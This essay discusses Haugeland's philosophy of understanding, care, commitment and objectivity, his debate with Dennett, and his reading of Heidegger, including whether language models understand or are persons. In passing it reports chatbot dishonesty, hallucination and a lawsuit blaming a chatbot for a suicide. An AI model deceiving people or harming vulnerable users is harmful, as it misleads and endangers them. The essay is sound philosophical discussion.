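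People's willingness to say that machines understand is weak evidence that they do, though. Crooked Timber's *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023) discusses Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining what something does by treating it as having beliefs and desires. The habit is so ingrained that even experts fall into it when they have reason not to, and it makes people inclined to regard the thing as a person. The post uses this to explain how a Google engineer came to believe that a chatbot was sentient. Defenders of the interpretive view can accept all this, as long as talk of beliefs and understanding keeps predicting what the machine will do.

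### Does caring need a body?

Some writers think machines can't care because they have no life to lose. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), a Heideggerian reading of machine learning, compares training a network with the life of a zebra. Both involve minimising some kind of error, but the zebra is mortal, and its fear and vulnerability are part of what it is doing when it avoids a lion, whereas the network has nothing at stake. The claim covers only AI systems "as currently conceived", much as Haugeland qualified his own with "at present".

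*Questioning Computationalism*, an online essay, discusses the related suggestion that intelligence may require something to strive for its own energy. The writer was baffled at first, because software can simulate competition. Genetic algorithms have done this for decades by keeping the best candidate solutions and discarding the others. The writer later saw some appeal in the idea but remained undecided.

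Another possibility is that caring depends on how a system is organised. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding some results over others. In *The evaluative mind*, a chapter of the third edition of *Mind Design*, Julia Haas takes its successes as a reason to see the mind as fundamentally evaluative. If she is right, valuing things could be part of how a machine works. But Haugeland required a system to have some view of who it is, and a chess program can learn to prefer winning without one.

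However, his own examples don't show that understanding requires a body. Lucifer is an angel and can't die, yet it is easy to imagine him feeling guilty. The rat's owner wasn't in danger either, but she stood to lose her dignity. The characters in these stories need to last over time and have a view of themselves that their own actions can damage. A joke about a fallen angel can't prove that such a being could exist without a body, but anyone who thinks a body is necessary needs an argument that Haugeland didn't give in 1979.

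Researchers have begun to look for something like a self in language models. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) cites work on introspection, self-recognition and self-preference in models, and a study by the AI company Anthropic of how emotion concepts function inside one. Ward, in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, treats agency, self-awareness and theory of mind (the ability to recognise what others think and want) as necessary for personhood, and finds the evidence about current systems "surprisingly inconclusive". Even clear evidence of a self-concept wouldn't settle whether a model cares, since it might represent itself with no more concern than it has for the moon. It is also unclear whether the self would be the trained network, a single conversation, or the character the network plays.

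### Lemelin and Browning on language models

Lemelin thinks both sides often make the same mistake of treating understanding as something one could build by adding parts. Optimists want to add more data or modules, and some sceptics say one special ingredient is missing, such as a sense of self. Lemelin calls such views "additive", a term he borrows from the philosopher Matthew Boyle, who argues that reason changes what people's perception is, rather than adding a layer on top of the perception they share with animals. Lemelin says caring transforms a being's abilities in the same way.

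Lemelin rejects the idea that people and language models both understand text by different means, as birds and aeroplanes both fly by different means. He links the first three holisms to the present, the past and the future, which Heidegger had joined in his account of care, and argues that a machine can't acquire them one by one as separate skills. He admits that Haugeland's paper invites the reading that it could. In one of his examples, a biologist who cares about getting cell division right can't draw distinctions as she pleases but has to revise them to fit the details, and her goals and her sense of who she is are tied to this work. Lemelin thinks that a language model has no such relation to cells or to anything else, so he doesn't count its processing of text as reading.

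This would explain why a model's success on Haugeland's tests needn't refute him, but it also makes it hard to say what would count against the view. If a model explained experiments and corrected its mistakes as well as the biologist does, Lemelin would still say that it didn't understand. He does cite a lawsuit by a mother who blames a chatbot for her son's suicide, which he treats as an expression of language models' indifference. But a system's design could cause or prevent such harm whether or not the system cared.

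*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) connects caring more closely with behaviour. It attributes hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods fluently, to their lack of "existential grounding", in Heidegger's sense of having a world that matters to them. But hallucination is poor evidence that caring is what models lack, because developers could presumably train a system to check its statements without making it care about anything, and people who care a great deal also make things up.

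Browning (2024), who co-edited *Giving a Damn*, responds in *Personhood and AI* to claims that language models have become a "who" rather than an "it". He thinks these claims rely on a Cartesian idea of a person, in which personhood depends on cognitive sophistication and the ability to solve common-sense problems. He prefers a social idea, in which a person acts autonomously, responds to norms and is culpable for what they do. He argues that language models fail by this standard, citing their dishonesty, inconsistency and offensiveness.

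People are often dishonest and inconsistent too, so these faults aren't enough to show that something isn't a person. We blame a liar because we think he is a person. Browning's point about culpability is stronger, and it doesn't depend on models continuing to make the mistakes they made in 2024, but it is hard to test. The online essay *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* points out that people used to check whether someone was responsible by asking for reasons, and language models can now give reasons whether or not they are responsible for anything.

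The question already has practical consequences. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) that draws on Haugeland objects that people have handed grave responsibilities, such as translating asylum petitions, to algorithms that are incapable of responsibility. A human translator who gets a petition wrong may lie awake over it and check the next one more carefully.

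## Objects, commitment and Heidegger

In the 1990s Haugeland asked how the correctness of anyone's claims can depend on the things they are about. A translator who lies awake over a petition, for example, is worried about whether her version is true to the original. Haugeland developed his view partly by arguing with Dennett about whether beliefs are real.

### Dennett's patterns

One could use the physics of an alarm clock's parts to calculate when it will ring, but it is easier to assume that the clock works as its makers intended and look at the dial. The best way to predict what people will do is usually to consider what they believe and want. If Ann wants to catch the eight o'clock train and believes it is on time, she will probably leave home by half past seven. Dennett calls this method the intentional stance, and he holds that anything whose behavior it reliably predicts really has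 beliefs.

Some philosophers suspected that this made beliefs merely useful fictions. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett compared beliefs with centres of gravity. A boat with a low centre of gravity is less likely to capsize, even though the centre of gravity is not a physical part of the boat. He was amused that some critics attacked the comparison because they thought centres of gravity were obviously fictions, and others because they thought them obviously real.

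His main argument was that prediction can succeed only where there is some order to exploit. A row of a thousand alternating black and white dots has a pattern because a few words can describe it. If the colours are random, describing the row takes a list of every dot. Ann's morning also has a pattern, which we can describe in terms of her beliefs and wants but would miss if we only listed her muscle movements.

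In "Pattern and Being" (1993), Haugeland complained that Dennett used "pattern" in two senses. Sometimes Dennett meant an orderly arrangement of elements, like the dots, and sometimes he meant whatever an observer can recognise, as people recognise a face without first picking out its parts. Haugeland built on the second sense, but an observer can recognise something wrongly, and her own reactions can't show that she is wrong. He argued that there must be standards, which he called constitutive standards, for what counts as an object of that kind, and that she must hold things to them.

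A piece of wood is a rook because it moves and captures as rooks do. If a player finds her rook on a square it couldn't have reached, she will decide that someone knocked the table or cheated, and put the piece back, rather than accept that rooks occasionally do this. If it kept happening and nobody could stop it, she would have to give up the game, and the piece of wood would no longer be a rook. Someone who accepted such moves and carried on wouldn't be playing chess. So Haugeland wrote that "adopting a stance is taking a stand", because he thought a stance was more than a useful way of looking at things.

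The standard for beliefs is rationality. If Ann says she must catch the train and stays in bed, we look for an explanation, such as a misread clock. If we never found one, for this or anything else she did, we would stop crediting her with beliefs. Henry Jackman, in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, objects that this makes irrational beliefs as impossible as illegal chess moves, even though nearly everyone has some beliefs that contradict others. Haugeland needs a looser standard for beliefs than for rooks, one that allows a good deal of irrationality before we stop crediting someone with beliefs.

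In *Back from the Drawing Board*, his reply in the same volume, Dennett (1993) admitted that he had slipped between asking whether a pattern is real and asking whether its elements are, but he denied that his two senses conflict. He argued that any sequence that isn't random has a pattern that some possible observer could recognise, where "recognise" means only telling things apart and reacting differently to them. He added that a reader may recognise the word "boat" from too far away to make out the letters, although only the letters distinguish it from "coat". Dennett was therefore "not convinced", since patterns can consist of elements even when nobody recognises them by way of the elements.

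He also declined to say what kind of reality beliefs have. He said he would feel obliged to answer once the specialists had agreed on the same question about smiles, haircuts and holes.

The example of "boat" shows that recognition needn't start from the elements. But a reader who sees "baot" can call it a misprint only because she holds printed words to a standard of spelling. A device that merely reacts differently to different shapes would treat "baot" as one more shape. Dennett's modest sense of "recognise" therefore leaves out the possibility of error that Haugeland was trying to explain.

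### How everyone can be wrong

In "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998), Haugeland wrote that any account of objectivity has a "fatal flaw" if it can't make sense of everyone being wrong. If everyone in a village takes a nod to be a greeting, it is one, so they can't all be wrong. But everyone can be wrong about whether the Sun goes round the Earth, so agreement within a community can't be what makes a claim true.

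Haugeland started from what he called mundane skills, the abilities to recognise things and deal with them. Jackman illustrates their limits with a man who takes an animal for a deer at a distance and for a cow close up. The two findings conflict only because deer don't turn into cows. People therefore also need what Haugeland called constitutive skills, the abilities to tell whether their findings, taken together, meet the standards for things of that kind. When one finding doesn't fit with the rest, the others can, in his phrase, "gang up on" it.

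Good standards rule out things that we would notice if they happened, such as a deer turning into a cow in front of us. Haugeland called such things conceivable but impossible, and he thought we could learn nothing about the world from a standard that ruled out none of them.

The last requirement is commitment. If people dropped a standard at the first awkward result, they would never discover that a result was mistaken, but if they kept it whatever happened, no result could show that the standard was wrong. So they must first recheck their results and improve their skills, then consider revising the standards, and abandon the whole practice if the impossible results persist. Haugeland called this an existential commitment. It differs from a promise to other people to follow the rules, because the prospect of having to give up the practice enforces it, whether or not anyone else objects.

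In the 1920s, physicists had to decide how far to go along this path. In beta decay, a kind of radioactivity, an atomic nucleus throws out an electron. The nuclei in a pure sample start out alike and end up alike, so if energy is conserved, the electrons should all carry off the same amount. But they came out with many different energies. In 1927 Charles Ellis and William Wooster tested whether the electrons were losing energy on the way out of the sample. They trapped the heat from a sample in a closed container, and the missing energy wasn't there. Niels Bohr was ready to give up the conservation of energy inside the nucleus. Wolfgang Pauli kept it, and in 1930 he suggested that an unseen particle was carrying off the rest. Experimenters detected the particle, now called the neutrino, in 1956.

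Astronomers had already tried the same thing with Mercury, whose orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's laws allow. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Nobody found the planet, and in 1915 Einstein explained the shift with a theory that replaced Newton's. Nobody could have known beforehand that keeping the accepted laws would work for beta decay and fail for Mercury. A good scientist therefore has to defend her standards stubbornly but be prepared to give them up.

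Haugeland took much of this from Kuhn, who described long periods in which scientists solve problems within a shared framework, or paradigm, and occasional crises in which persistent anomalies lead them to replace it. Haugeland added an account of what scientists must be like for a crisis to be possible. In particular, they must be troubled by results that their paradigm rules out.

Jackman doubts that this makes objects independent enough of us. Our identifications can turn out to be false, but on Haugeland's view our standards can only turn out to be unworkable, and to change them is, in his words, "to change the game itself". Jackman borrows a case from Putnam in which we discover that all the cats there have ever been were robots. Most of us would say that we had been wrong about cats, but according to Jackman, Haugeland has to say that there never were any cats.

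Haugeland could answer that his standards are at least not arbitrary, because they can fail when tested against the world. But this doesn't explain how people could have been talking about cats all along. When we say that Newton was wrong about gravity, we assume that he and Einstein were talking about the same thing. In a late essay, "Letting Be" (2007), Haugeland admitted that it was "a difficult and vexing problem" to say how the things in Newton's physics relate to those in Einstein's.

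Others thought he made commitment too solitary. Bennett Helm, in his essay for *Giving a Damn*, argues that people commit themselves jointly to getting things right, and that nobody could take responsibility for getting things right unless others could hold them responsible. The beta decay example partly supports Helm, since the physicists spent years checking one another's results. But groups also agree on mistakes, and correcting them then takes someone who cares more about the results than about the group's approval.

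### A condition on minds

In "Authentic Intentionality" (2002), Haugeland turned this account of science into a condition for having a mind. A thought is about something only if it can be right or wrong, and the thing it is about must determine which. He argued that this requires thinkers who won't put up with conflicts among their findings. In his interview with Pagondiotis, he distinguished two kinds of responsibility. A scientist exercises the ordinary kind when she works to bring theory and observation into line. She needs a deeper kind when years of work have failed and she has to face giving up the whole theory. He thought original intentionality of the human sort depends on some people being capable of the deeper kind, at least sometimes.

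Cognitive scientists had studied how a system could follow norms and even use them to correct its own errors, but not how it could take responsibility for the norms themselves. Haugeland concluded that they wouldn't explain the mind until they could explain freedom and the capacity to love. By love he meant, roughly, devotion to things as they are, without imposing one's will on them.

Haugeland excluded computers because a machine can't refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority, whereas a person can refuse an order. Someone might say that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is just following a higher-priority rule. Haugeland called this "absurd, and even vile", which is more a protest than an argument. His own point about levels also weakens his case. A person can refuse an order even though their neurons can't refuse to fire, so the obedience of a computer's processor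 doesn't show that nothing running on it could refuse.

The condition also seems to deny minds to animals and infants. A frog will snap at any small dark thing that flies past, including a pellet. On Haugeland's view, nothing about the frog settles whether it has mistaken the pellet for a fly or correctly spotted a small dark thing, so he would credit it with only an imitation of intentionality. Josefa Toribio revises his account to allow a middle category, "mindless misrepresentation", in which a creature gets something wrong without malfunctioning or being responsible for the mistake. This seems a sensible description of frogs, provided that something else, such as what the frog's eyesight evolved to detect, can make the snap a mistake. Haugeland denied that biological functions could do this.

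He had a better answer about children. Since only some people need to have the deeper responsibility, a child could share in a way of thinking that the adults around her take responsibility for. This answer works better for a four-year-old than for a newborn. But developmental psychologists have found that babies of about five months look longer when a screen seems to pass through a solid box. The babies seem to notice that something impossible has happened, though they don't recheck their results as a scientist would. If this is an early form of what scientists do, then the capacity comes in degrees, and it would be odd to say that only people with its most developed form can have thoughts about objects.

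### Dasein, death and resoluteness

Haugeland found the same structure of standards and risk in *Being and Time*. Heidegger asks what it means for something to be, and he approaches the question through Dasein, the entity that already has some understanding of being. This understanding is mostly practical, in the way that a carpenter understands what a hammer is by being able to use one.

Haugeland took Dasein to be a way of life that people share, whereas most readers take it to be the individual human being. He described the dispute as "approximately, me against everybody else". In "Heidegger on Being a Person" (1982), he compared a person's relation to Dasein with a single game's relation to the sport of baseball, or a remark's relation to the language it is made in. English exists only because people speak it, but it isn't any of its speakers, or all of them together. He later counted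 sciences as Dasein too.

In 1982 Haugeland still thought that shared norms were enough to make things what they are. People copy their neighbours and correct anyone who deviates, and the resulting customs determine what counts as a hammer or a marriage. His slogan was "all constitution is institution". But on this view a whole community can't be wrong. Rouse points out in an editorial note to the 1982 essay that Haugeland later rejected the slogan. At least some people must also take responsibility for keeping the customs answerable to the things they concern.

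This led Haugeland to an unusual reading of death. Heidegger describes death as a possibility that Dasein lives with all the time, and distinguishes it from the event that ends a person's life. Haugeland took it to be the possible collapse of a way of life whose understanding of things has proved untenable. The eighteenth-century chemistry that explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston died in this sense while its practitioners were still alive. Joseph Priestley defended the theory until he died in 1804, by which time hardly anyone else was practising chemistry that way.

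For Haugeland, Heidegger's "anxiety" is what Kuhn called a crisis, when people can no longer rely on the framework that made sense of what they were doing. An ordinary factual mistake is different, because people can correct it and carry on as before. Resoluteness means living wholeheartedly by an understanding of things while accepting that it may fail and have to be abandoned. A resolute person is like the physicist who insists on the conservation of energy but would give it up if the results left no alternative. Heidegger's word for such a life is usually translated as "authentic", but Haugeland preferred "owned", because the person has made the shared way of life her own responsibility.

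Haugeland never finished the book that was to defend all this. The manuscript's seven chapters, from "The Being Question" to "Being-in as Such", stop before the end of the first of the two divisions of *Being and Time*. Heidegger discusses death and resoluteness in the second division, so Haugeland's views on them survive only in separate essays. Rouse edited the chapters for continuity and placed them between two early papers and the late ones. He also included a glossary of Haugeland's translations and the proposal that won Haugeland his Guggenheim Fellowship. Rouse's footnotes show where Haugeland changed his mind.

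Many Heidegger scholars admire Haugeland's reading but do not believe it is what Heidegger meant. The philosopher Taylor Carman called the volume "a kind of creative dialogue". A review of *Dasein Disclosed* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that in the years before *Being and Time*, Heidegger explicitly denied that experience could confirm or refute a person's basic priorities as it does a scientific claim. On this point the reviewer finds Haugeland closer to Edmund Husserl, Heidegger's teacher. The objection is serious because Haugeland's reading depends mostly on the comparison with science. Haugeland would have replied that he was following the direction of an unfinished book, since Heidegger published only part of what he had planned.

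Blattner criticised Haugeland's reading of death in print in 1994, but he accepted more of what Haugeland said about conscience. In his essay for *Giving a Damn*, he credits Haugeland with seeing that the everyday life described in the first division depends on the guilt and conscience described in the second. But he locates the owned life in situations where a particular person has to depart from what anyone in her role would normally do. A nurse might break a visiting rule for a dying patient, even though nursing itself is in no danger of collapse. This seems closer to what most people mean by conscience.

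Dreyfus asked whether anyone would survive the collapse to open up a new world. Haugeland could reply that the people survive, since Dasein isn't people. Denis McManus raises a harder objection in *Beholdenness to entities and the concept of 'Dasein'*. Haugeland held that scientists can interpret their results only by using the theory that those results may refute. If scientists abandon the theory, McManus argues, they lose the results too, and it is hard to see what the results showed or how they could guide anyone to a better theory. Yet Mercury's orbit counted against Newton and in favour of Einstein, because astronomers could keep using the same observations. Some skills and findings must therefore survive the theories they help refute. This makes it easier to see how people learn from a collapse, but it means the collapse is less complete than the word "death" suggests.

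### "Two Dogmas of Rationalism"

In his posthumous essay, Haugeland attacks two assumptions that he thought philosophers shared without noticing. He called them positivism, the claim that the world consists entirely of facts, and cognitivism, here the claim that the mind is only the intellect.

One argument against positivism is that scientists know things they can't fully state. An experimenter's knack for getting a clean result is part of what she knows, but a list of facts would leave it out. Another argument concerns laws. "Energy is conserved" could be only a true statement about everything that has happened so far. Physicists treat it as a law when they refuse to accept a measurement that violates it and look for the error. According to Kraatz, Haugeland held that propositions don't do anything by themselves and that people give them their status. He concluded that the "must" in "energy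 must be conserved" expresses a stand scientists take and isn't part of the fact they are stating.

When Haugeland presented the paper at Georgetown, Mark Lance, a philosopher there, pointed out that people also use such words without taking a stand. A physicist in 1930 could have said, "If energy must be conserved, there is a particle we haven't seen," without committing herself to conservation. Haugeland conceded that his account covered only free-standing claims. Lance thinks this limit would have been fatal to the account if it were real, but that Haugeland conceded too much, because one can also explain words such as "if" and "not" by what people do with them.

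Against cognitivism, Haugeland argued that discovering the truth takes integrity as well as intelligence. Two researchers may know the same facts and reason equally well, yet one may still leave an inconvenient result out of her paper. McDowell replied that a broader idea of reason would already include the honesty she lacks. He also thought that taking a stand on a proposition presupposes understanding it, and that facts and propositions therefore can't be as secondary as Haugeland made them.
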